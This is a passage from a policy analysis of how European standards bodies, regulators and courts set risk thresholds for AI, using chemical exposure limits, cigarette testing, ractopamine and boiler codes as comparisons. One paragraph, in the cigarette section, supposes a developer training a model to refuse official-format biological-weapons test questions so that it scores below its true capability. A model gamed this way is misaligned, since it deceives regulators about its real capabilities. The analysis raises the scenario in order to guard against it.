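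None of the four organisations was set up to represent bystanders who could die in an engineered pandemic. ANEC could argue that representing consumers includes protecting their lives, but its expertise is in matters such as product safety and unfair treatment. A body writing a biological-weapons threshold would need public-health specialists with no stake in the developers, and a source of funding to pay them.

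Better representation could also make agreement harder. *Standardised bias?*, an article on how the AI Act's standards deal with discrimination, reports a dilemma raised by commentators. Standards bodies can settle questions of value themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or seek consensus among groups whose interests may be too far apart. If developers insisted on 60% and public-health experts on 30%, they might only settle, after more meetings, on 45%, which neither side could justify.

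### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed modelling the changes on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy and new laws.

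Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September and sent the Commission 13 questions, including how many members of JTC 21 came from industry, consultancies, public authorities, universities and civil society. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety. This is close to the critics' central claim, and it came from an official whose job is to be impartial.

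The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline. It had no official statistics beyond the survey result. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

That is a good argument against excluding companies, but the complaint also asked for disclosure, which would not exclude anyone. Members of parliament can usefully listen to a lobbyist if they know who pays the lobbyist. The Commission defended keeping drafts and minutes private, saying they have no legal effect and citing CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On disclosure rules like those for expert groups, it replied that their effect on the two bodies' business model would need to be assessed, and that the bodies' internal rules were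 their own affair.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the standards work and how it tries to include more groups. Important transparency issues remained, and she asked for a meeting by mid-June about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. She found that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. She announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance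 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's finding covers only the Commission's conduct, because she has no power to investigate private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. It does not settle whether business dominates JTC 21, and the Commission is not legally bound to follow her suggestions. Her confidence in the Commission's review is also more convincing for a standard on record-keeping than for one that must define "acceptable" risk.

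The Commission's request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped different groups to take part. In a future request, which would need no new legislation, the Commission could require these reports to include the number of experts by type of employer, the hours each group worked and the survey's response rate, and require CEN to publish them. This would not identify anyone or give away text that CEN sells. If a committee set a pass mark for a biological-weapons test, the public would also need to know who employed the few people who drafted it, and which clients were paying any consultants among them.

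## Earlier risk limits shaped by private and consensus bodies

Outsiders cannot trace who shaped JTC 21's drafts, but two researchers did so for an older committee that set limits for chemicals in workplace air, using some of its minutes and letters that survived in US government files. American regulators made hundreds of the committee's limits law. Disputes over cigarettes and a livestock drug also left good records of how technical bodies handled a choice about risk.

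### Company data behind workplace limits

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private association of workplace-health specialists. Its first members were public officials, but it has never been part of the government. Since 1946, a volunteer committee has published limits on the concentration of chemicals in workplace air. The *TLV/BEI Position Statement* describes these limits as conditions under which ACGIH believes nearly all workers can be exposed repeatedly without harm.

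In 1970 Congress passed a workplace safety law, to be enforced by the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Because the agency needed rules quickly, the law gave it two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without its usual procedure. *The Wages Are Still Bitter* dates the adoption to 29 May 1971. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), about 400 of the exposure limits came from ACGIH's 1968 list, by way of an older federal rule, and about 25 came from the body now called ANSI.

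Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined ACGIH's published reasons for its limits on just under 600 substances. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important for 104 of the limits and was the only basis for 15 of those. They could find written copies of far less than half of this information. Herbert Stokinger, the committee's longtime chair, told them that some of it had arrived by telephone.

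Deciding what was "important" took judgment, and Castleman and Ziem accepted that other experts would produce a slightly different list. Their examples are harder to dispute. For one iron compound, ACGIH cited a DuPont study in which none of six rats died. DuPont's report also recorded that all six had shrunken testicles, but ACGIH's summary left this out, and nobody knows whether DuPont told the committee about it.

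Company employees also drafted the reasons for limits on their employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, counted more than 40 Dow Chemical products that the committee had assigned to Theodore Torkelson, a Dow toxicologist. ACGIH listed these employees as consultants and said they did not officially vote. Not voting did little to limit their influence, because a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances and the unpaid members had no time to check each other's work.

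The committee was slow to lower its limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. In 1961 Torkelson reported effects in animals at 100 parts per million (ppm) and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed cutting its limit from 500 ppm to 50 ppm, but postponed the change at Torkelson's suggestion after Stokinger met 50 company representatives in 1966 and heard that 50 ppm might be too low. It moved to 200 ppm in 1971. In 1974 it emerged that workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA cut the legal limit from 500 ppm to 1 ppm. The industry met the new limit and soon returned to growth. The committee did not lower its own limit to 5 ppm until 1977.

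These records do not prove that Torkelson was protecting Dow, and the stricter figure had been Torkelson's own, which counts against that suspicion. But committee members should not have to choose between their employer's costs and other people's lives, and ACGIH had no rule to prevent that conflict.

The committee did need the companies. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated most workplaces, university researchers relied on industry for funding, and companies held most of the data on exposed workers. Stokinger complained in 1969 that the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances was "pathetic". The European Commission makes a similar point to defend having AI companies on JTC 21. This need is a good reason to collect company data, but it does not justify basing a limit on data that nobody else can examine.

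### Were the limits too lenient?

*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) checked ACGIH's exposure limits against 158 pairs of data from the studies ACGIH cited, each giving an exposure and the share of people it harmed. Some people were harmed at or below many of the limits. The limits also correlated more closely with the exposures measured in the studies than with the rate of illness, which suggests that the committee tended to choose levels that industry could already meet.

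One change to the limit for lead fits this explanation. In 1957 the committee raised it from 0.15 to 0.20 milligrams per cubic metre, and later published its reasons, noting that many industries had found the lower figure difficult to achieve. The committee lowered the limit back to 0.15 in the early 1970s.

Although ACGIH now says that it bases its limits solely on health, its committee acknowledged in 1948 that it was balancing health against the cost to industry. The limits that became law in 1971 therefore probably included judgments about how much illness was worth tolerating to save money. The list gave only concentrations, and Congress never examined the judgments behind them.

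Companies also had a legal reason to want official-looking limits. Castleman and Ziem quote a 1935 plan by industrialists facing large claims for lung disease, who wanted approved dust standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits". Manufacturers later used ACGIH's limits this way, arguing in court that they had expected exposures to stay below a level experts considered safe. A safe harbour for AI developers would write the same defence into law.

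ACGIH has mainly replied that regulators misused its advice. ACGIH's *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* (1988) said the limits were "not developed for use as legal standards". Its 2002 position statement added that ACGIH is a scientific association, not a standards-setting body, and that governments should not adopt its figures without first analysing cost and feasibility. This is a fair criticism of Congress and OSHA, but it does not explain why Dow's toxicologist drafted the reasons for limits on Dow's products.

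Dennis Paustenbach defended the committee in a 1990 editorial, quoted in *ACGIH*, an internet discussion post (Hamilton, 1996). He pointed out that early members had published more than 50 papers on their approach and invited criticism, and he thought that people today would regard them as zealots for workers' health. That may well describe many of them, but it does not address the complaint about unpublished data.

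According to Castleman and Ziem, ACGIH responded by removing the references to company letters while mostly leaving the limits alone. It had not reviewed the limits in the previous five years for 85% of the substances whose published reasons it revised in 1991. It also relied on members to tell the chair if they thought they had a conflict of interest. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) sets stricter aims, including a review of peer-reviewed literature and a process free of conflicts of interest.

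### Why the 1971 limits stayed in force

OSHA adopted the limits in a single step but could not change them the same way. In 1980, the US Supreme Court rejected its rule cutting the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. The court held that OSHA first had to show that workers faced a "significant risk" at 10 ppm. The justices suggested, as an illustration, that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but not a 1 in a billion chance.

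OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 45,000 a year. OSHA took this number, the best-known figure for excessive risk in American workplace law, from an example in a court opinion, even though the justices had warned against treating the test as a "mathematical straitjacket".

In 1989 OSHA tried to update the whole list. It lowered 212 limits and added 164, using ACGIH's newer list to select the substances. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. Most industry and labour groups supported the update, but some companies sued because they thought the evidence was insufficient, and some unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. Government researchers had separately criticised 98 of ACGIH's limits as not protective enough.

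The lawsuits challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out all 428. It held that OSHA had to explain the risk from each substance and show that each affected industry could comply. Nobody had asked for such evidence when the old limits were adopted in 1971, so they came back into force with less support than the ones the court had rejected.

OSHA then tried a shorter list of 60 priority substances, which it identified in the mid-1990s. It narrowed the list to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years, and changed none of the limits. At a meeting in 1996, almost every group agreed that the limits needed updating, but none fully supported OSHA's way of doing it. OSHA now describes many of its own limits as "outdated and inadequate" and recommends that employers consider stricter ones, including ACGIH's.

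If the 1989 estimate was right and exposures had stayed the same, each decade of delay would have led to about 6,800 more deaths. The true figure is probably lower, because OSHA found that exposures to some of the chemicals had since fallen without a new rule.

A legislature could repeat this mistake with AI by adopting a committee's 60% pass mark through a quick procedure and then requiring full proof for any later change. Benzene has not changed since 1971, but a test for AI models may be out of date within a year. An expiry date in the law would help, because somebody would have to defend the pass mark again before it could be renewed.

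### The holes in a cigarette filter

Elected legislators set the EU's limits on cigarette emissions, which are 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide per cigarette. But the law requires a machine to measure these emissions under ISO standards, which a committee wrote with the tobacco industry's participation.

Most cigarette filters have tiny holes around them. When the machine draws a puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes, so less air gets in. Suppose the holes supply 60% of each puff and the machine measures 8 milligrams of tar, so the cigarette passes the legal limit of 10. A smoker who took the same puffs with every hole covered would get roughly 20 milligrams, twice the limit.

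A stricter method, Canadian Intense, blocks all the holes and draws 55 millilitres every 30 seconds, about three times the ISO method's rate of 35 millilitres per minute. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested 100 brands with the holes blocked. The readings were at least twice as high as under the ISO method, and for some brands more than 20 times as high. The campaign site TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* puts emissions in actual use at two to three times the ISO reading on average.

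Neither machine smokes the way a person does. Few smokers cover every hole, so the stricter method may overstate what some of them inhale. But legislators who set a limit of 10 milligrams presumably meant the amount a person inhales from a cigarette, and the ISO method can be wrong about that amount by a wide margin.

In the summer of 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, and 14 other organisations asked the national product safety authority to enforce the limits as they apply to real smoking. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam sent the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-160/20.

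The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), a press release on the ruling of 22 February, explains why the judges upheld the law. They held that legislators may refer to standards from a body such as ISO, whose methods were the only ones this law named. The foundation cited a World Health Organization treaty that protects tobacco policy from the industry's interests. The judges replied that the treaty does not forbid all industry participation, so the industry's role at ISO did not make the law invalid. They declined to consider the foundation's studies of the test because all of the studies appeared after the EU adopted the law in April 2014.

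The foundation won on one point, that the ISO texts did not bind the general public because they had never appeared in the Official Journal. They still bound the manufacturers, who could obtain them. If the Dutch court found that the ISO method did not bind the foundation, it would have to ask whether the method measured what a cigarette releases when people smoke it as intended, and whether it provided a high level of health protection. Volpato suggested in *Transparency and Legal Certainty of the References to International Standards* that the ruling might please people who want global standards to meet EU guarantees of legitimacy and democracy.

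The Rotterdam court then ruled that the ISO method failed this test because it took too little account of smokers blocking the filter. The authority, Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and others appealed, and the case returned to the Court of Justice. In April 2026 that court held that the public must have free access to the ISO methods, as described in the section on access. But it also held that the foundation could not insist on a different method, because it had seen the ISO ones (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026).

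After nearly eight years, the campaigners had established a right to read the test, but the test itself had not changed. The judges did not find the test accurate in either ruling. The directive lets the Commission adapt the measuring methods, and campaigners now want it to.

The same thing could happen with a law that set a 60% limit and named one official test of biological-weapons knowledge. A developer could train its model to refuse questions in the official format, and the model might then score 58% on the test but 75% when a researcher reworded the questions. Under the reasoning in the cigarette cases, a regulator could have to accept the 58% score. Legislators can avoid this by describing what the test must measure and requiring a public authority to replace the test if a model's score stops reflecting what the model can do for a determined user.

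### A food limit adopted by two votes

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada allow it, and their meat exporters wanted an international limit on the traces that remain in meat. The EU and China ban the drug.

The decision belonged to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a body of member governments run by two United Nations agencies. Codex normally works by consensus. World Trade Organization rules give its limits force, because a country that follows them can easily defend its food rules, while a stricter country may have to justify its rules scientifically.

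Independent experts advised Codex that residues below the proposed limits would not harm people. The EU's food safety authority had argued in 2009 that the main human study, of only six healthy men, was too weak to support a limit. Codex members could not agree on the limits in 2011. In a joint statement, the chief American agricultural negotiator and a senior agriculture official blamed "political considerations" for the failure to adopt limits they regarded as science-based.

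On 5 July 2012 Codex voted on the ractopamine limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports 69 votes in favour and 67 against, with seven abstentions. Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* lists the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied. Supporters made up 50.7% of the countries voting for or against, and fewer than half of the 143 that took part. The same proposal would have failed at ISO, which would have required 91 of 136 votes, and under CEN's 55% rule.

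The vote gave exporters a legal argument but did not persuade their opponents. A Commission spokesman said the EU would keep banning ractopamine and meat from animals treated with it (eFeedLink, *EU against international limit on ractopamine*, 2012). In October, EU agriculture ministers deplored the adoption of a standard by simple majority (Agence Europe, *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*, 2012). Alemanno and Capodieci expected the drug to set off another transatlantic trade dispute (*Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

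The Codex limits had more effect in Taiwan, where the government already wanted to admit American beef but opposition parties had asked it to wait for Codex. The day after the vote, Shih (2012), in *Opposition urged to change stance on US beef imports*, reported that a government spokesperson was urging those parties to accept the new limits as a reference. Taiwan's parliament relaxed the rules for beef later that month. An international limit can evidently settle an argument between people who have agreed to defer to it, even if it passed by only two votes.

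Each side at Codex accused the other of ignoring science, but more science could have settled only part of the dispute. A larger human trial might have persuaded governments worried about the drug's effect on heart rate. But many Europeans object to giving healthy animals drugs to make them leaner, and no residue limit would address that objection.

### What consensus does to a disagreement about values

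A committee can sometimes settle a disagreement about facts by running a study, but it needs another way to decide how much danger to accept, and the method it chooses affects who gets what they want.

Delegates find it easiest to agree on a word. Those who want a 30% pass mark and those who want 60% can all vote for "acceptable", since each can read it as their own figure. The developer that applies the standard, or a judge after an accident, then makes the real decision.

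They can also keep talking, which favours whoever prefers the current situation, and that is not always industry. While Codex argued, exporters had no international limit to use against countries with bans. Employers, however, benefited from the dispute between OSHA and its critics, because the lenient limits of 1971 stayed in force. AI has no catastrophic-risk threshold yet, so a long negotiation would mostly suit developers that do not want one.

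A committee may also settle on the figure that its most reluctant important member will accept. Suppose 20 of a committee's 30 members prefer a 40% pass mark, and the other ten represent countries with large AI companies and will not accept anything below 55%. If all the members would rather have a weak standard than none, they will probably agree on 55%, although two-thirds of them consider it too high. The result would be different if the cautious countries were prepared to walk away instead.

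Consensus can also produce a strict limit. In 1969 ANSI issued an industry consensus standard of 10 ppm for benzene, when ACGIH's scientific committee still allowed 25 ppm. OSHA adopted ANSI's figure. Companies may accept a strict limit if they already meet it or fear stricter regulation from the government.

Finally, the members can vote, which usefully produces a definite limit and a public record of who opposed it. But a standards body's authority depends largely on the claim that all the important parties can accept the result, and the 69 to 67 vote at Codex showed that they could not. A parliament can act on such a narrow majority because the losers may win the next election and reverse the law. The countries that lost at Codex had little prospect of a reversal, because they would have faced much the same members in another vote.

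### Boilers and pressure vessels

The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is probably the strongest example in favor of private risk limits. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts and then Ohio wrote rules for building boilers, and manufacturers faced the possibility of different rules in every state. ASME issued a common code in 1914, and states and cities gradually made it law.

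The code's safety factor sets how close to failure a vessel may operate. For many vessels, the early editions used a factor of five, which limited stress to one-fifth of what would break the steel. ASME lowered the factor to four around 1950 and to 3.5 in 1999. For steel that breaks at 420 megapascals, the permitted stress rose from 84 megapascals to 105 and then to 120. A private committee made this choice about risk all three times, and few people outside engineering objected.

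They had little reason to object, because serious explosions became rare even as pressures rose. The code was not the only cause, since steel, welding and inspection also improved over the same period. But engineers could see how vessels built with one safety factor had performed before they moved to the next. Manufacturers, owners and insurers all lost money when a vessel burst, so the companies on the committee had strong reasons to want the rules to work. Inspectors independent of the manufacturer also checked the vessels.

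ASME's committees had produced good results for several decades, but companies could still misuse them, and ASME still needed a rule on conflicts of interest. In 1971 the vice-chair of the subcommittee responsible for a boiler safety device was also an executive at the device's leading maker. The executive and the subcommittee's chair helped draft a question to ASME about a rival's product. The chair then wrote a reply that cast doubt on the product, and sales staff showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law.

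### How far the comparison carries to AI

The boiler code worked under conditions that a threshold for catastrophic AI risk would mostly lack. The two most important concern how people find out that a limit is wrong and whether those who reject the limit can protect themselves.

| Limit | How people could find out it was too lenient | What those who rejected it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Explosions, soon and often | Cities and states could set their own rules |
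| Workplace chemicals | Illness, sometimes decades later | Employers could be stricter; workers could do little |
| Cigarettes | Laboratory tests under other conditions | Smokers could try to quit |
| Ractopamine | Larger human studies | Countries could keep their bans, at some legal risk |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Misuse trials and near misses, or a catastrophe | Very little, if the harm crosses borders |

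A narrow vote would be much harder to defend for AI, for the reason given in the last column. The 67 countries that lost at Codex could still keep ractopamine out of their shops. A country that lost a vote on a biological-weapons threshold could ban an AI model at home and still suffer a pandemic that someone started with it elsewhere.

AI has worse accident data than even workplace chemicals, which did their harm slowly but eventually left victims whom doctors could count. Vinyl chloride caused such a rare cancer that a few cases were enough to raise the alarm. A committee on catastrophic AI risk would have to rely on tests and expert estimates, many of them from the developers. This would put it in a similar position to ACGIH in the 1960s, tempted to accept a company's assurance that its experience had been good.

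That resemblance is the most useful part of the comparison because it doesn't depend on how chemicals or AI models cause harm. A committee could refuse to base any threshold on a company's results unless independent reviewers had seen the full data, confidentially if the details were dangerous. It could also bar employees from drafting the limits that apply to their employer's models. Under either rule, ACGIH could still have learned what Dow and DuPont knew if the companies were willing to share it. If they were not, only a law requiring disclosure would have helped.

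Selection bias limits what these cases can show. The three disputes are well documented because somebody sued, complained or lost a close vote, and the boiler code is included because it succeeded. Most limits attract no attention. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that Codex adopted more than 20 new standards, many with several provisions, at the session that voted on ractopamine. The American feed industry's association, which supported the limits, called the vote only the third in Codex's 49 years, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). Consensus therefore seems to work for most food limits, though probably because few involve a serious conflict of values.

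Castleman and Ziem drew their count of 104 substances from ACGIH's whole list, so it is some evidence of the committee's normal practice. Their detailed histories cover lead and a handful of carcinogens, chosen because the stakes were high, so they cannot show how often company influence made a limit worse. A researcher could estimate that by drawing a random sample of limits from one year, recording who drafted each, and checking how many were later found to be too lenient.

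## Writing the European standards for the AI Act

JTC 21 has had to seek consensus on Europe's AI standards under a legal deadline. Companies needed the standards before August 2026, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect, but the committee had finished only one by then. The delay led the standards bodies to shorten their procedure and legislators to change the law.

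### Two requests and the missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline it set. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that covers only high-risk systems and follows the articles of the final law.

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. Euronews (2025) had already reported in April, two months before the second request, that the two bodies expected the work to run into 2026.

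Slides shown to the Council of the EU projected the first standards for the second half of 2026 and listed several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus among many groups takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. That inexperience complicates the case for wider participation. A committee on biological misuse would need public-health specialists, most of whom would be new to standards work. It would have to give them time to learn the procedure or leave the drafting to the company employees who already know it.

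### The February 2025 review

Two months before the original deadline, the European Commission reviewed all the drafts. About a dozen officials from its digital department and in-house research service assessed them against a checklist that outside consultants normally use. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main faults were in the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

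Those are basic faults to find so late. Poor fit between standards can also weaken protection. If a standard on risk leaves the choice of tests to a standard on accuracy, and the accuracy standard leaves it to the one on risk, neither specifies how many attempts a tester should make. But none of the main faults the Commission named concerned how much risk the drafts would allow.

One criterion in the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A maximum score of 60% on a biological-weapons test would easily meet this criterion, while a rule that a company must have competent staff and choose its own limit fits it much less well. Yet JTC 21's later draft on risk management has headings on management responsibilities and the competence of personnel. The committee could hardly have avoided this,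 because the AI Act itself requires companies to run management systems.

### The fast track of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI projects that did not serve the Commission's request, although they accepted that the market needed some of them, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes further measures the boards took two weeks later, which were meant to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

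The small group that finished the six most delayed drafts would send them to the working groups only for information and final comments. The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if national members had approved the draft at the public enquiry. In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported that specialists involved in the work strongly opposed the decision, and some critics thought it broke the bodies' internal rules. According to the law firm CMS, CEN and CENELEC were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure, but drafters within the system argued that the change would probably seriously harm standardisation.

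Whoever is right about the internal rules, postponing the comments is hard to reconcile with CEN's definition of consensus, because a comment held for the next version doesn't affect the text that companies follow in the meantime.

Suppose a public-health agency points out during the enquiry that a 60% pass mark is unsafe because the test leaves out an important laboratory step. If national members have already approved the draft, CEN could publish the standard with the flaw. If the Commission then cited the standard, developers would gain the presumption of conformity while JTC 21 worked on a correction.

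CEN and CENELEC have a reasonable defence. The enquiry remains open to everyone, national members who think a draft is unsafe can vote against it, and late standards leave companies unsure what the law requires. The boards also consulted ANEC, ETUC and the two other EU-funded organisations, though that doesn't mean these organisations agreed.

CEN did hold a formal vote on EN 18286. The standard appeared 189 days after its enquiry closed, so publishing straight after the enquiry would have saved at most about six months.

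The delay that led to steps being dropped from the procedure threatened companies' compliance plans, not people's lives. After a near miss with a biological weapon, a committee would be under much more pressure and might drop more steps. Or its members might insist on every step because a mistake could kill so many people. JTC 21's experience with subjects such as data quality gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

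### The drafts in December 2026

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Pending; German enquiry closed 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Pending; sent to enquiry in 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Pending; draft issued in July 2026 |
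| Other requested standards | Accuracy, robustness, data quality and conformity assessment | Pending; under development in October 2026 |

The "pr" marks a draft. Unless several standards appear in the last weeks of December, the fast track will have missed its own target.

JTC 21 has come closest to the question of tolerable risk in its draft on risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, takes the same approach. Under the draft, a provider must write a policy for choosing its criteria, then apply the criteria to each risk that remains after safeguards and to all the remaining risks together. An annex covers the evidence for the criteria.

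Parts of the draft would be useful against catastrophic misuse. It covers misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee, including deliberate misuse, so a provider could not ignore attackers just because its instructions forbid attacks. The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself, in line with the European concept of risk.

But two providers could follow the same procedure and one might accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident while the other accepts only 1 in a million. Under the draft, providers are to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. This narrows the range for a product with many competitors and a long safety record, but it would do little to narrow it for a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure.

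JTC 21 has thus avoided deciding how much risk society should bear, as its critics wanted. But it leaves that decision to the provider, which has no better claim to make it and has a financial interest in the answer. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, a provider that follows the procedure could gain the presumption of conformity for a risk level it chose itself. A market surveillance authority could still challenge that level, but the standard would contain no figure to compare it with.

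DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November 2026. JTC 21 could still change the draft in response to comments, though adding a maximum level of risk would reverse a choice stated in the draft's scope.

### Postponing the law

The rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. Companies had no standards to follow, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay both.

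Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the rules would have applied six months after the Commission decided that standards or other adequate support were available, or twelve months after for regulated products. Without that decision, they would have applied from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

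Parliament and the member states kept those last two dates and made them fixed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, lists the late standards as a reason for the change. The Parliament's briefing also mentions delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of rules would have applied.

So a private committee's slow progress helped delay a law by 16 months for one group of systems and 12 for the other. Elected legislators made this decision openly, which is much better than letting regulators quietly ignore the rules. But the legislators had few good alternatives by then, and voters who wanted the protections sooner could not remove anyone on JTC 21.

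Fixed dates are safer for catastrophic risk. If a biological-weapons rule took effect only once a standard was ready, a developer that wanted no threshold would benefit from every month the committee spent arguing. The final dates in the Commission's proposal would have limited this benefit but not removed it. With a fixed date, a developer that delays the standard has to comply without the standard's guidance.

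The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, with a code of practice in place of standards. The comparison with standards slightly favours the code, but the code covers a few large developers and gives them no presumption of conformity. JTC 21 had to write standards for thousands of companies in many industries.

### No standard on general-purpose models

None of this work covers the systemic risks of general-purpose models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to the code of practice.

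JTC 21 is unlikely to have started such a standard on its own initiative. The freeze of September 2025 barred it from registering new work outside the request until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The German enquiry on risk management closed only in November 2026, so the freeze probably still applied in early December.

There is therefore no European text that could be checked for catastrophic-risk thresholds. The draft on risk management defines "provider" broadly enough to include companies that develop general-purpose models, but its requirements concern AI systems and the duties for high-risk ones. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on such a model would apply the standard to the tool, not use it to decide whether the underlying model could help a terrorist.

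The EU could most easily prevent JTC 21 from choosing the risk threshold through the wording of a future standardisation request. The Commission could request a method for measuring how much an AI model helps people develop biological weapons, and state in the request that legislators will set the threshold. If it asked only for a standard that keeps systemic risk "acceptable", the committee would probably let each developer define "acceptable", as it has done for high-risk systems.

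### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the conditions for common specifications, the technical requirements that the Commission writes itself. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a cited standard. Common specifications can cover the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk.

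The Commission may not use this power whenever it likes. It must first have asked for a standard, and one of these things must have gone wrong:

- no European standards body accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited standard on the subject, and none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission has never requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it cannot yet write a common specification for them. Even if every EU government wanted a public biological-weapons threshold under this article, the Commission would first have to request a standard from a standards body, and that request would have to fail.

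In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It valued standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and it wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. But it was concerned about the delay and was considering other measures, such as guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

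This decision was defensible for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC were late but aimed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, so the Commission might have struggled to show that no standard was likely within a reasonable time. It had already proposed to postpone the rules. Writing ten sets of requirements with a small staff could easily have taken longer than waiting for the standards.

| | Harmonised standard from CEN | Common specification |
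|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts in a private committee | The Commission |
| Who votes | National standards bodies | National governments |
| Votes needed | 55% of votes, with 65% of the population | 55% of member states, with 65% of the population |
| Parliament's role | Can trigger a formal objection after citation | Can object that the Commission exceeded its powers, but has no veto |
| Access | On sale, or from the Commission on request | Free in the Official Journal |
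| How long it lasts | Until revised or withdrawn | Until the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements |

The two voting rules are almost identical, so the main difference is who votes. A government that approved a 60% pass mark could lose an election over it, while national standards bodies don't face elections. The Commission would also have to give reasons for the figure, and the EU's courts could review those reasons. On input and throughput, a common specification is clearly the more legitimate way to set a level.

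The Commission lacks the expertise to design a biological-weapons test alone and would have to borrow many of the committees' experts. It would need much less help to choose between threshold levels once independent testers had explained what each would mean. Parliament's limited role is another weakness, because a threshold for the risk of mass death arguably belongs in legislation.

Article 41 does not fit that division of labour well, because it treats common specifications as a temporary replacement for a missing standard. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification. Governments could approve a 45% limit in 2028, and a committee's standard could replace it with a 60% limit in 2030. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, but only if it were willing to reject three years of work because of one limit.

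### The proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

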